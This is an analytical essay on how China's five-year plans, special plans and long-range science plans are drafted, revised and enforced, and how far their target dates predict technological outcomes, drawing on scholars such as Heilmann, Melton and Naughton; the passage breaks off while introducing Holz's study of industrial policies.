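# How far five-year plans and long-range science plans set China's technology timetables

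## How China's technology plans are made and what their targets mean

Since 1953 the Chinese government has steered its economy with five-year plans, which set out goals, projects and figures. The fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. The government has also issued a handful of longer plans for science and technology, some running twelve or fifteen years. Many of these documents name dates. The science plan of 2006 set a target for research spending in 2020, and the current five-year plan sets one for the number of patents in 2030. How well such a date predicts what will happen depends a good deal on which document it appears in and what kind of figure it accompanies.

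### From the Party's recommendations to the work programme

A five-year plan is a set of documents that different bodies write over several years. The Communist Party writes the highest-ranking one, a short and fairly general text of recommendations that its Central Committee approves in the autumn before the plan period begins. The State Council, China's cabinet, then has its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, turn the recommendations into a longer text, the plan outline. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, approves the outline the following March. People usually mean these two texts when they talk about "the five-year plan".

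The fifteenth five-year plan shows how long even a top-level plan takes to prepare. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, traces it back to July 2024, when the Central Committee passed a resolution on economic and social priorities. Drafting ran from January to October 2025 under a working group headed by Xi Jinping, the Party leader. Six research teams visited the provinces, and staff reportedly condensed more than a million comments into about 1,500 suggestions. The Central Committee adopted the recommendations in October 2025, and the legislature approved the outline on 12 March 2026. Harris finds that the outline adds detail to the recommendations but keeps to their main topics, so the Party document gave the gist of Beijing's intentions for 2030 five months before the outline was approved.

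The special plans sit below the outline, and each covers one field, such as energy, railways or science. *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012* (Heilmann and Melton, 2013), which draws on interviews with planning officials, puts the number of national special plans under the eleventh plan (2006–2010) at roughly 160. Many came out late in the period. Provinces, cities and counties also write their own plans, and ministries then issue work programmes that set out who does what, by when and how superiors will judge the result. These programmes can take another year or two to appear. By then the plan is close to its third year, when the formal mid-term evaluation begins.

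In the autumn of 2026, the fifteenth five-year plan was still being turned into more detailed plans. In late September the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organisation, presented its own plan for 2026–2030. China Daily's *Plan prod for research, high-tech and innovation* (2026) lists chips, AI, quantum technology, brain-computer interfaces and nuclear fusion among the academy's priorities. A day later the science minister, Yin Hejun, set out his ministry's priorities for the same years at a press conference. The priorities listed in Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026) overlap heavily with the academy's. Neither news report gives a year for any particular breakthrough, and six months after the outline, the public accounts of the science plans were still mostly lists of fields.

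Heilmann and Melton trace an older goal through the successive layers of planning. In March 2006 the outline of the eleventh plan set a 20 percent cut, by 2010, in the energy China used per unit of economic output. Work had already begun under a special plan on energy conservation from 2004. A month after the outline, planners published a programme with savings targets for the country's thousand biggest energy users. In September, after long negotiations, the State Council issued a separate target for each province. Guangdong had written 13 percent into its own plan and ended up with 16. Shanghai had proposed 15, and the national planners raised it to 20. Procedures for reporting and monitoring energy use arrived only in 2007 and 2008, so officials lacked the basic tools to run a major part of the programme until late 2008, with two years left. China still came close to the 20 percent target.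 The 2006 outline gave the size and date of the cut but very little about how to achieve it. On this evidence, it was a very important step in a process that started earlier and kept changing long afterwards.

NPC Observer's *NPC 2026* (2026), a running commentary on the legislature, describes this procedure as resting until recently on a mix of written rules and long-standing habit. On the day it approved the fifteenth plan, the Congress passed the first statute on how officials draft, approve and carry out five-year plans. CGTN (2026) quoted Tong Weidong, a legislative official, as promising that the law would secure the plans' "continuity, stability, and authority".

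China's law on national development plans protects the five-year outline fairly well, judging by the Chinese text, which *Law on National Development Plans* (Wei, 2026) sets beside its three earlier drafts. Changing the outline takes a proposal from the State Council, the agreement of the Party leadership and a vote of the legislature's standing committee (articles 20 and 21). Central government money must go first to the outline's major tasks and projects (article 27). Special plans have to follow the outline, but article 24 allows them to be adjusted "in good time" under the relevant rules, with no vote. The law defines a national development plan as the five-year outline plus any long-range goals attached to it, which leaves out a separate fifteen-year science plan. As far as this law goes, then, the government can change a target year that appears only in a special plan or a science plan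 much more quietly than one in the outline.

The new rules give provinces somewhat less freedom over their plans. In 2006, the national planners received provincial plans only after the provincial congresses had voted on them, and four overworked officials had to check them all. Article 36 now requires provinces to submit their drafts for alignment before the vote. The requirement is not in any of the three earlier drafts of the rules that Wei reproduces, so it must have been added at the last stage, between December 2025 and March 2026.

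### Two words for "plan"

Chinese has two words for "plan", and the difference matters when reading a plan's dates. *Jihua* means a set of orders. Under the Soviet-style system that China adopted in 1953, officials set mandatory production targets and allocated the resources to meet them. *Guihua* means a strategic framework. *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006) defines it as a comprehensive, long-term development plan, whereas *jihua* suggests the contents and procedures of an action about to be carried out.

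The five-year plan officially became a *guihua* in 2006, about a decade after it had stopped working like a *jihua*, a set of orders. In 1993 the Central Committee told planners to base their work on markets. In the ninth plan (1996–2000), they presented their targets as forecasts for the whole economy and listed only a few very large investment projects instead of all the major ones. Heilmann and Melton report that planners suggested the new name while preparing the tenth plan, but the top leaders accepted it only in the run-up to the eleventh. The 2026 law still uses *jihua* for the annual plan, in which the government breaks the five-year figures into yearly ones.

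None of this means that the state gave up commanding things. It became choosier about what to command.

### Binding and indicative targets

The eleventh plan introduced binding targets, which government bodies must meet and which can count in officials' performance reviews. Unlike the old economic quotas, which set what producers had to make, these targets bind officials, and planners described them as promises by the government. Indicative targets, which some translators call "anticipatory", state what the government expects or hopes for and carry no formal penalty if missed.

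The counts below for the eleventh and twelfth plans come from Heilmann and Melton. Those for the fifteenth come from the table of indicators in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation by a project on Chinese legal reform.

| Plan | All targets | Binding | Target for research spending | Its kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh (2006–2010) | 22 | 8 | Share of GDP up 0.7 percentage points | Indicative |
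| Twelfth (2011–2015) | 27 | 16 | Share of GDP up 0.4 percentage points | Indicative |
| Fifteenth (2026–2030) | 20 | 8 | Growth above 7% a year | Indicative |

The research spending target is indicative in all three plans. The binding targets are mostly for things the government itself provides or regulates: farmland, pollution, forest cover, pensions, and in the fifteenth plan also grain and energy capacity. The fifteenth plan's three innovation targets are all indicative. Besides research spending, they cover high-value patents, which should rise from 16 to more than 22 per 10,000 people by 2030, and the digital economy's core industries, which should grow from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of GDP. The closest thing to a binding technology target is probably the non-fossil share of energy, set at 25 percent by 2030, but it doesn't specify which technology to use.

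The research spending target is also modest. China's research spending grew by 9.1 percent in 2025, so growth could slow noticeably and still meet the 7 percent target. The table has no 2030 figure for research intensity, the share of GDP spent on research and development, which was 2.8 percent in 2025. Estimating it requires an assumption about economic growth.

Under the last chapter of the outline, officials are supposed to divide up and assign responsibility for binding targets, which the chapter links to public services, the environment and security. For indicative targets, which it links to industrial development, they are supposed to create favourable policies, institutions and laws. So when a technology goal has a target year, the government has usually committed itself to helping meet the goal but hasn't ordered anyone to do so.

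Still, the label on a target can mislead in the other direction, because much of the state's effort in technology goes through projects. A megaproject is a large research or engineering programme that the central government selects, funds and assigns to a lead agency. Cao and colleagues count 13 engineering megaprojects and four science megaprojects in the 2006–2020 science plan. One of the engineering projects covers high-end chips, electronic components and basic software, and the science projects include quantum research and nanotechnology. The organisation running a megaproject has an interest in keeping it going. Critics at the time accused the science ministry of championing national programmes partly to enlarge its own budget and standing. If they were right, a megaproject may well continue after it has stopped being useful, which seems unlikely for an indicative patent target.

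### The long-range science plans

Megaprojects belong to a tradition that runs beside the five-year cycle and is almost as old. Its main documents are these:

- 1956–1967: the twelve-year science plan. Cao and colleagues call it the most celebrated of China's science plans and count the nuclear-weapons and space programmes among its achievements. The central government picked priority projects and massed people and money behind them, and the planners of 2006 took this as their model.
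- 1986: the 863 programme, a state programme for high-technology research that takes its name from its starting date, the third month of 1986. It is a funding scheme with no fixed end year, and its Chinese name uses *jihua*.
- 2006–2020: the National Medium- and Long-Term Plan for the Development of Science and Technology, or the 2006–2020 science plan for short.
- 2021–2035: the intended successor. The science ministry began preparing it before 2021, but the government published no text when the period opened, as it had in 2006.

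Outsiders could follow the making of the 2006–2020 science plan better than that of any other, at least at first. Preparation began in 2003, when the government mobilised more than 2,000 scientists, engineers and company executives to study 20 areas, from farming to national defence. Economists and foreign scholars also took part. The process then closed to outsiders as officials reworked the 20 groups' reports and looked for compromises. Drafting was contentious by most accounts, and it dragged on until Premier Wen Jiabao had to step in to narrow the priorities.

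One dispute was over whether China should develop its own technology or keep acquiring it from foreign companies. Some economists wanted the plan to build on China's strength in manufacturing and to keep encouraging multinationals to bring in their technology, which they thought was the cheapest way to upgrade. Most of the scientists and engineers replied that foreign firms could no longer be relied on to transfer advanced technology. The scientists and engineers won, and "indigenous innovation" became the plan's slogan. The dates in the final text were therefore negotiated, and they reflect who prevailed as well as what the experts believed was feasible.

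Observers disagree about how much dates like these shape events. Some think the plans hold China to its course because officials tie budgets, projects and careers to the goals, which makes the goals hard to abandon. Others think the government revises or drops its goals so routinely that a date holds only until circumstances change. A third view is that planners mostly write down what firms are already doing, so a year in a plan is closer to a forecast than to a decision.

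## The view that plans hold China to its course

The people who help make China's plans are the warmest supporters of the view that plans keep the country on course. In *Explanation of the Draft Law on National Development Plans*, Li Hongzhong (2026), a vice-chair of the legislature's standing committee, urged the country to follow "one blueprint" to the end, with each set of leaders carrying on the work of the last. Li also told delegates that China had drafted, carried out and completed every plan since 1953 under the Party's leadership. Yan (2025), a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more measured in the newspaper essay *Linchpin of progress*. Yan accepts that planners adjust their goals from one plan to the next, but describes most revisions as "incremental rather than fundamental".

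The best-known academic defender is Hu Angang, a Tsinghua economist who worked on the tenth, eleventh and twelfth plans and their evaluations. Hu (2013), in *The Distinctive Transition of China's Five-Year Plans*, compares the market and the plan to a person's hands and concludes that "two hands are always better than one". He credits the plans with getting central and local governments to pool their resources in large programmes, and believes this makes China better governed than the mature market economies of the West. Hu is defending how well plans work, and doesn't argue that they are hard to change. His history is also hard to reconcile with Li's, because he calls the period from the 1956 Party congress to the end of the Cultural Revolution in 1976 destructive for policy making.

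Heilmann and Melton strengthen the view by explaining why officials who would prefer another course might still follow the plan. If their explanation is right, China's programmes continue because officials have already tied plans, budgets and careers to them.

### New leaders inherit an old plan

China installs a new government in March of years such as 2003, 2008 and 2013, and begins new plans in years such as 2006 and 2011. A new premier therefore works for about three years under a plan that someone else wrote. Heilmann and Melton call this "plan lock-in" and argue that incoming leaders cannot openly discard their predecessors' goals. When Wen Jiabao became premier in 2003, for example, the tenth plan ran until the end of 2005. Planners reviewed it internally that year, and the main changes from the review went into the eleventh plan. On the same calendar, the government that takes office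 in March 2028 will inherit the fifteenth plan, which runs until the end of 2030.

A new government can abandon a goal without saying so openly, by leaving it in the text and ignoring it. It also gets an early chance to change the plan, because the mid-term evaluation starts a few months after it takes office. No change of top leader has tested the lock-in since late 2012, when Xi Jinping took over the Party during the twelfth plan. He has been in charge for the drafting of every plan since.

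### Targets in officials' performance reviews

At lower levels of government, the pressure to follow the plan comes through promotions. The Party controls appointments at every level, and since 2006 it has judged leading officials partly on the plan's binding targets. Oliver Melton, then an economist at the US State Department, testified in a personal capacity to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Commission's *China Ahead of the 13th Five-Year Plan* (2015) quotes him calling the binding targets "a sort of veto over career advancement" for leaders who miss them.

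Every year, the city of Chongqing assigned six binding targets to its county governments. Under Guangdong's rules, city leaders who missed their energy targets would fail their reviews and lose their place at the annual awards ceremony, and the province would block new energy-intensive investment in their districts. Officials change posts more often than the plan changes, so many answer for targets their predecessors accepted.

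The reviews have limited power to enforce the plans, however. Heilmann and Melton found that an official might be scored on as many as forty targets, but that most officials knew only a handful really counted. Historically, those were economic growth, population control and social stability. A binding target could join them if leaders in Beijing kept insisting on it.

### Copies in ministries and provinces

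Once the legislature has approved an outline, ministries and local governments write its goals into their own plans. They have a practical reason to do so, since Wen told a State Council meeting in 2003 or 2004 that the government would approve no investment project missing from a multiyear programme. Anyone who later wants to drop a national goal has to contend with all these plans and the people who budgeted around them.

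Hu measured how closely provincial plans copied the national plan by the share of their indicators that matched or reflected national ones. That share was 43 percent in the ninth plan (1996–2000), 53 percent in the tenth, 83 percent in the eleventh and 75 percent in the twelfth. In the twelfth plan, it was 34 percent for economic indicators and 87 percent for the rest, which include education and technology. These figures probably overstate how closely provinces followed Beijing, because a province can copy an indicator but set a lower target, as Shanghai and Guangdong both did with energy.

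Provinces can also abandon what they copied. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of the new planning law, lists plans that change when staff or leaders do among the faults the law is meant to correct. The law would have been less necessary if local plans had reliably outlasted the officials who wrote them. The analysis also finds the link between planning and budgets underdeveloped, and the penalties for unauthorised changes too vague to be effective. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the national planning agency, acknowledged a related problem when he introduced the first draft in April 2025, saying that the plans' goals and the government's policy tools did not always fit together. The legislature's gazette prints his speech alongside Li's.

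### Projects and their defenders

A project also creates groups that depend on it. An agency has hired staff for it, a city has given it land, and firms have invested expecting orders. They are likely to fight to keep it, even if planners in Beijing change their minds about it.

The best evidence for this concerns local industries. Melton told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that when solar panel makers ran into overcapacity, many local officials increased their funding instead of cutting it. They wanted to save the local company, and they also expected Beijing to merge or close the weaker firms eventually, so owning one of the largest was an advantage. This inertia kept factories running that national planners might have preferred to close. Programmes with strong local defenders may hold China to a course that its current plan no longer recommends.

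Evidence on research agencies is thinner. The old accusation that the science ministry championed programmes for its own benefit doesn't show that lobbying saved any particular project. Heilmann and Melton also argue that lobbyists had less to gain from the five-year plan itself after 1996, when planners stopped listing most investment projects in it. The lists have since grown again to some extent. The fifteenth plan contains 109 major projects, according to *China approves 2026–2030 blueprint to drive next phase of modernization* (Awan, 2026). These projects give agencies and provinces a good deal to compete for and later to protect.

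### How the 20 percent energy cut worked

The eleventh plan's target of cutting energy use per unit of output by 20 percent is the best-documented case of these pressures working together. Planners expected the economy to grow by 7.5 percent a year, which would make it about 44 percent larger after five years. Meeting the target would limit the increase in energy use to about 15 percent, compared with 44 percent at the old rate of use per unit of output.

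When Beijing divided the cut among the provinces, Shanghai and Guangdong both asked for easier targets, arguing that their industry already used advanced technology and had fewer easy savings left. After the national planners objected, a committee of experts in Shanghai reconsidered, and the city accepted the full 20 percent and had to budget more for energy-saving equipment. Guangdong's experts backed the province, but the planners and the State Council imposed 16 percent anyway. Heilmann and Melton report that such targets, once settled, were written into performance criteria and contracts and were effectively fixed until 2010, although some renegotiation remained possible.

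The drive also reached individual companies. The national programme for the thousand biggest energy users grew out of a 2003 trial in Shandong province of energy-saving contracts with single firms, backed by subsidies and evaluations. Guangdong helped to supervise 27 of the firms in the national programme and made its own list, which grew from 625 companies to 914 by 2008. The province gave city and county governments responsibility for most of the companies on its list, so a fairly junior official could be accountable for a particular cement works.

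A study by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American research centre, found that by the end of 2008 China had achieved only about a third of the savings it wanted by 2010, while the thousand firms had already achieved 95 percent of theirs. The firms' targets may have been too easy, but the difference suggests that it helped to give each company its own target and an official to check it. Savings sped up as the remaining rules came into force, so the country still came close to its target. The twelfth plan set a target of a further 16 percent cut.

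The result warrants caution because local governments supplied much of the data on which their superiors judged them, and some manipulated their environmental figures. Outside assessors nevertheless accepted that the drive had broadly succeeded. China's earlier record supports their view, since it missed many of its environmental goals under the ninth and tenth plans, which had no binding targets.

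It's harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the planning system. Wen took a personal interest in the energy target and kept it a priority through the financial crisis of 2008–2009, when local officials had strong reasons to put growth first. Heilmann and Melton doubt that a premier can use that much political capital on many goals at once, and conclude that a less important plan might have been neglected.

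### Which of these pressures reach a research goal

Most technology targets are indicative, and indicative targets are largely unconnected to officials' careers. In testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Melton said that the Party left indicative targets out of officials' evaluations, except for GDP growth, which it kept at a lower weight. The exception shows that the Party can grade officials on an indicative figure when it wants to. But no governor's promotion is likely to depend formally on the fifteenth plan's figures for patents or research spending.

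The 2008 mid-term evaluation of the eleventh plan allows a rough comparison of binding and indicative targets. Four of the plan's targets were still unmet. Evaluators thought the energy target could be reached, but classed the other three as behind schedule: the service sector's share of GDP, its share of jobs, and research intensity. Only the energy target was binding, and only that one put local leaders' careers at risk. Wen's personal backing for the energy drive complicates the comparison, but the result is what one would expect if indicative targets do little to change officials' behaviour.

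Making research goals binding might not help much either. According to Melton's testimony, targets work when officials have the means to meet them and no strong reason to do something else, when progress can be measured from reliable data, and when the list is short. The energy target came reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Beijing could tell Guangdong to cut its energy use per unit of output by 16 percent, but it can't set a similar percentage target for progress toward a working fusion reactor. Patents are easy to count, but a province under pressure to produce more can file weaker ones. Melton warned that tight deadlines and measurable targets often reward this sort of superficial result.

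National plans can influence research more easily through copying and contracts. Provinces readily repeat national technology goals, and Heilmann and Melton place technology policy among the fields that Beijing runs largely by agreement with provinces and companies. These agreements set both targets and funding. A province that signs one makes a commitment rather than a forecast, even if the underlying national target is indicative.

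Large projects probably have the most protection. According to Yan, officials manage major projects with countdown schedules and progress tracking, and had "fully implemented" all 102 in the fourteenth plan (2021–2025). The claim appeared about four weeks before the plan period ended, and Yan does not say whether "implemented" means finished. Even a strict schedule would mainly govern spending and construction, because managers can promise to complete a laboratory by 2030, and be punished if it is late, but cannot promise what scientists will discover there.

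Some official media commentary accepts this limit. Mei, writing for the state broadcaster in December 2025, praises China's "unwavering commitment" to its long-term blueprint, then explains that officials generally may not lower binding targets on livelihoods, public safety and the environment. But they can revise or replace targets that technological shifts, external shocks or tight budgets may affect. All three could easily affect a goal for advanced chips or fusion within five years.

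## The view that plans are routinely revised or dropped

China's leaders have dropped more plans than the official talk of following "one blueprint" suggests. Barry Naughton, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, has compiled a long record of these failures. In *Bringing the Economy to Life*, Naughton (2021) finds that by the mid-1990s leaders had abandoned four consecutive five-year plans halfway through. The count presumably begins with the fifth plan (1976–1980), which was part of a longer Ten-Year Plan.

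### Four abandoned plans

Officials drew up the Ten-Year Plan for 1976–1985 in 1975, neglected it during the struggle to succeed Mao Zedong, and revived it in 1977. It put steel and chemicals first and relied on foreign factory equipment, which China would pay for mainly with oil. In July 1977 planners proposed importing $6.5 billion worth of industrial plants over eight years. Chinese leaders, returning with very high hopes from their first trips abroad in years, raised the figure at one meeting after another. By the summer of 1978 the State Council had approved $80 billion. At the end of that year China held $167 million in foreign exchange reserves, enough for five and a half days of imports.

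Planners had also assumed that China would produce 250 million tonnes of crude oil in 1985. Actual output that year was 125 million tonnes, and the petroleum ministry had already discovered in 1978 that it could not raise exports at all. In December 1978, within days of the Central Committee meeting that began market reform, the veteran leader Chen Yun cut back the plans for 1979 and 1980, knowing that this would end the whole Ten-Year Plan. Naughton argues that the reforms depended on this decision, because it freed resources that the government used to import grain and ease its demands on farmers.

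The next three plans failed in the opposite direction, as Naughton's growth figures show.

| Plan | Planned growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth (1981–1985) | 4% in industry and in agriculture | 12% in industry, 8% in agriculture |
| Seventh (1986–1990) | 7.5% | 10% up to 1988, then a sharp slowdown |
| Eighth (1991–1995) | 6% | 12% |

The eighth five-year plan called for slow, balanced growth after the inflation and political turmoil of the late 1980s. Then Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, restarted the market reforms, and by 1995 the economy had grown 76 percent from its 1990 level, compared with the 33.6 percent planners had projected.

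Plans were "abandoned" in two different ways. In 1978 Chen Yun deliberately scrapped a plan. In the later cases, the economy grew so much faster than planners expected that their figures stopped being a useful guide. These were mostly errors in forecasting the whole economy, and they are weak evidence of whether a government will keep funding a particular laboratory. For example, the 863 research programme began during this period and continued, although its budget was small.

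Planners responded by making later plans less specific. In the ninth plan (1996–2000) they set no growth target, partly because China had reached Deng's economic goal for 2000 five years early. The tenth was vaguer still. Harris likewise finds that plans since 1979 have become more regular but less prescriptive. If later plans seem to have held up better, one reason is that they contained fewer commitments that could be dropped.

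### What Zhu Rongji stopped

Zhu Rongji became premier in March 1998, midway through the ninth plan, and scaled down the central government's large industrial projects, including its three flagship investments in high technology. If new leaders were as tied to an inherited plan as Heilmann and Melton believe, he should have moved more cautiously.

In chipmaking, the government had started a joint venture with the Japanese company NEC in 1995. It ran late and over budget, and Zhu's government did not start another. In nuclear power, two large projects had been under way since the 1980s, one using a Chinese design and one a French design, and Zhu approved no further plants. The state had also tried on and off since the 1970s to build large airliners. After cooperation with foreign partners broke down in 1997–98, Zhu declined to resume the effort without them.

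Zhu also removed many of the people who might have objected. He abolished most of the industrial ministries and turned 242 of their research institutes into independent enterprises. He cut the staff of the main economic agencies from 1,768 to 1,040 and stripped the planning commission of its authority to draw up industrial policy. Planning inertia depends on agencies that would lose from a change, and a determined premier can abolish them.

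Of Zhu's three decisions, only the one on airliners came close to dropping the goal. With chips, he changed the means. The government still wanted a chip industry, and in 2000 it opened the field to private and foreign investors and offered tax breaks to any producer. By 2003 eight new plants were running and another 13 were under construction, all of them private or foreign-invested. With nuclear power, he changed the timetable, keeping the existing projects but postponing any expansion. All three fields, including airliners, came back as megaprojects after 2006, as Naughton (2021) points out in *The Turning Point*.

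Anyone trying to predict a date needs to know whether leaders have changed the means, changed the date or dropped the goal. A change of means can leave the date where it was, or even bring it closer, as it may have done for Chinese chips. A change of date moves the forecast by some number of years, and dropping the goal makes the old date useless for forecasting. A newspaper report that Beijing has "revised its plan" could refer to any of these, and most of the evidence since 2000 is about changes of means.

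### How revision became routine

Many special plans come out late, and some run on into the next period, so it's often hard to tell a revised plan from one that was still being drafted. When a special plan appears in the third year with new subsidies or a different lead agency, officials may have changed their minds, or they may only have finished drafting it.

Local trials also regularly lead to changes in plans. In 1993 the Central Committee decided that some plans should start in selected places and spread only after officials had learned from the trials there. These trials later expanded considerably. In January 2009 the central government adopted a programme for the Pearl River Delta, the industrial region around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, with 24 authorised experiments in areas ranging from financial markets and public hospitals to joint bases for research and production. A programme for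 the Yangzi Delta followed in 2010 with 25 more.

Heilmann and Melton interviewed officials about these schemes and found that planners in Beijing saw them as a way to correct the national plan, while provincial officials wanted permission to do what national rules might otherwise forbid and a chance to impress their superiors. Beijing tolerated this because it got tested policies in return.

China Policy concludes from the 2026 planning law that Beijing now fixes the scope, tools and risk limits of local pilots in advance, so that the pilots refine the national design instead of offering an alternative to it. If officials apply the law this way, national planners will have fewer unexpected results to learn from.

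The mid-term evaluation is the formal occasion for second thoughts. The new law, in the text that Wei reproduces, turns it into a fixed sequence (articles 30 and 32):

1. The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments assess progress, and the State Council produces a report.
2. The Party leadership has to agree to the report before it goes any further.
3. The legislature's finance and economic committee, with other committees, makes its own study and gives it to the standing committee.
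4. The standing committee debates the government's report and sends back its comments.
5. The State Council considers the comments and replies in writing.
6. Delegates and the public receive the report, the comments and the reply.

The first draft of the law, from April 2025, had neither the written reply nor the duty to publish. Legislators added both in September. The final version also added a phrase limiting publication to "an appropriate manner", which leaves the government some room to decide how much people see.

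Lower-level governments also evaluate their own plans. For the fourteenth plan (2021–2025), a template on one local government's website called for each office's results up to mid-2023 and a forecast for every indicator in each year to 2025. Offices also had to describe how conditions at home and abroad had changed and suggest responses. In principle, such reviews would give Beijing plenty of warning that a deadline might be missed.

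Officials may not take these evaluations seriously. Li and Han (2018), researchers at the State Council's think tank and at Tsinghua University, criticised weak rules, methods and accountability, and called for independent evaluators. Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, may illustrate these problems. It spent 600,000 yuan on its evaluation of the fourteenth plan. In its *2023 Project Performance Self-Assessment*, the Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission gave the evaluation project 100 points out of 100. The district government approved the report on 23 November 2023, the Party's local leadership on 24 November and the local congress's standing committee on 27 November. This schedule left little time for debate over the contents, though some may have taken place.

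### What the evaluations changed

The best-documented mid-term evaluation, the 2003 review of the tenth plan, led to the binding targets, which came in only with the next plan.

The evaluation of the fourteenth plan was more ambiguous. In December 2023 Zheng Shanjie of the planning agency told the legislature's standing committee that 16 of the plan's 20 main targets were on track. The other four were energy consumption, carbon emissions, air quality and childcare places, according to the South China Morning Post. Xinhua's *China works to meet 14th Five-Year Plan targets* (2023) reports that Zheng promised measures to ensure China met its existing targets. He did not propose easier targets for the four that were behind.

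Like the eleventh plan, the fourteenth set a binding target for energy use per unit of output, this time a cut of 13.5 percent by 2025. Between 2020 and 2023 the figure fell by only 2 percent, according to an analysis cited in Climate Home News' *China steps away from 2025 energy efficiency goal* (2024). To meet the target, China would have needed to cut it by about 6 percent in each of the two remaining years.

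In March 2024 the planning agency set a goal of a 2.5 percent cut for the year. Engineering News' *China sets tougher energy efficiency goal after falling behind on 2025 targets* (2024) describes this as a tightening, because the goal for 2023 had been 2 percent and the actual cut was 0.5 percent. However, the new goal was a retreat from the five-year target, though it was not announced as one. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, also noted that the government's annual work report in 2022 gave no target for the coming year, and that the 2024 report mentioned the 2023 miss only vaguely.

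Yin (2025), in *China can meet most 2025 climate targets, except carbon intensity goal*, reports that by April 2025 the energy target was no longer challenging, because officials had adjusted the method of calculation while keeping the goal and the date.

Something similar happened with the eleventh plan's celebrated 20 percent cut. After the plan began, statisticians raised their figure for China's energy use in 2005 by 5 percent, and planners measured the cut from the higher figure. Naughton thinks this made the target significantly easier to meet, though he doesn't believe anyone faked the result. If officials can do this with energy, which they measure in agreed units, they could do it more easily with a vaguer goal such as a "world-leading" chip industry.

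### What the 2026 law requires

The planning law took effect on 12 March 2026 (Caixin, *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning*, 2026). It requires the Party leadership and the standing committee to approve any change to the five-year outline. The State Council may propose a change only after an evaluation finds it necessary. Once the standing committee approves the change, officials must publish it promptly and report it to the next full session of the National People's Congress.

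Zhang Huiqiang, a planning expert at a state research centre on urban development, told China City News that the law on national development planning would end a situation in which administrative factors influenced how much force a plan had. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) puts less emphasis on change and describes the law as codifying proven practices.

Although the law makes it harder to change the outline openly, it does less to prevent the methods officials used on the energy target. Article 23 requires planners to break the main five-year figures down into annual targets, so leaving one out, as happened in 2022, would now be difficult to defend. But the article doesn't expressly require the annual targets to add up to the five-year figure, and nothing in the law prevents a change in how statisticians calculate the result. Special plans, which contain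 most of the detail on technology, need no vote. An official who wants to avoid a target date therefore has several easier options than asking the standing committee to change it.

### The argument over "reinvention"

Heilmann and Melton draw a different lesson from this history. They argue that planning was reinvented after 1993, when commands gave way to broad priorities, local trials and regular reviews. In *The Return of Planning in China*, a reply published in the same journal as their 2013 article, Naughton (2013) praises their research but doubts that the new system achieves what planners want from it.

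Part of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Naughton borrows a distinction from the Chinese economist Wu Jinglian between plans that allocate resources by command and plans that coordinate policies to achieve a result. Only the second kind is compatible with markets. Naughton suspects that binding targets belong at least partly to the first kind, since local officials must meet them but may choose almost any means. He notes that California's government also sets emissions targets and makes power companies buy renewable energy, but nobody there thinks the state has a planned economy.

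He is also less impressed by the energy drive. China nearly met its target, using about 19 percent less energy per unit of output in 2010 than in 2005, but it had made similar progress in earlier five-year periods, apart from a very poor one in 2001–2005. Some of the improvement might have been a return to the old trend. More importantly, the target was meant to serve the larger aim of moving China away from heavy industry and towards services and knowledge. Heilmann and Melton concede that this shift was the least successful part of the campaign. Investment rose to record levels instead.

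The two sides also tell the history differently. Naughton sees the decade after 1993 as a successful period of building markets, during which planners retreated. He places the real turn after 2003, when Wen Jiabao's government had much more money and the planning agency offered a direct way to spend it. Chen and Naughton (2016), in *An institutionalized policy-making mechanism*, also date a dramatic shift in technology policy to 2003. By contrast, Heilmann and Shih, in *The Rise of Industrial Policy in China, 1978–2012*, follow a core group of industrial-policy advocates who kept drafting programmes throughout the 1990s and whose agenda came to dominate under Wen. These accounts can be reconciled, because Zhu could stop the projects without changing the minds of the people who had wanted them, and some of those people were still active when funding returned.

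Naughton expects his opponents to answer that Chinese officials and companies really do work with a complicated mixture of market and political signals, and that scholars have to understand the system as it is. Heilmann and Melton's article probably contains a better reply. They argue that trials and mid-course reviews let planners avoid the rigidity that ruined older planned economies. If they are right, frequent revisions are evidence that the system works.

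This answer is convincing where officials changed the means, as they did when a trial in one province grew into a national energy programme, but weak where they redefined a target they were about to miss. The answer also makes the theory hard to test, since planners would get credit both for sticking to a plan and for changing it. A fairer test is whether the goal stays the same after the means have changed several times.

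Naughton, Xiao and Xu (2023) describe China's industrial and technology policies since the mid-2000s as "in a constant state of flux", but argue that most of the changes follow a steady path. The government kept building up its planning machinery, and its ultimate purpose shifted from economic growth towards security. That shift may make goals harder to drop. A premier who regards chips as a matter of national security has a reason to keep funding them even when they lose money, whereas Zhu could give up on an airliner as a bad investment.

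## The view that plans follow firms and markets

A plan can match events because planners wrote it after the events had begun. On this view, Chinese officials notice which industries are growing, list them in the plan and set target years that companies would probably have met without it.

### Growth before 2006

In *Bringing the Economy to Life*, Naughton argues that market reform, rather than the plans, shaped China's economy between 1978 and 2005. Reform reached different industries at different times, in what he counts as seven waves. The government usually started with whichever sector was in the worst trouble, and farming came first. From 1979 officials relaxed the quotas that farmers had to sell to the state and paid them better prices, and between 1980 and 1982 rural households across the country received land to farm as they chose. Families soon had labour to spare, and villages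 opened small factories that competed with state-owned firms, which had enjoyed monopolies since the 1950s. Reform then moved on to the cities.

Each wave changed what China produced, which helps explain why growth outran the plans of the 1980s and early 1990s. Naughton writes that planners increasingly felt their job was to get out of the way.

This is good evidence that plans didn't drive growth in those years, but weaker evidence that firms managed without the state, since the government also decided on the reforms. The success of village factories making simple consumer goods does little to explain how a country comes to build its own airliner. Naughton himself thinks the government went back to steering industry after 2003, so testing the argument also requires more recent data.

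### Did investment follow the policies?

*PRC Industrial Policies Postdate Rather than Lead Economic Activity* (Holz, 2020) is the most direct test of this view. In 2004 the State Council left most investment decisions to investors and, in principle, stopped requiring private firms to get approval. After that, officials tried to influence investors partly by publishing policies that named favoured industries. For six sets of these policies, Holz checked whether investment had grown faster in the industries they named.

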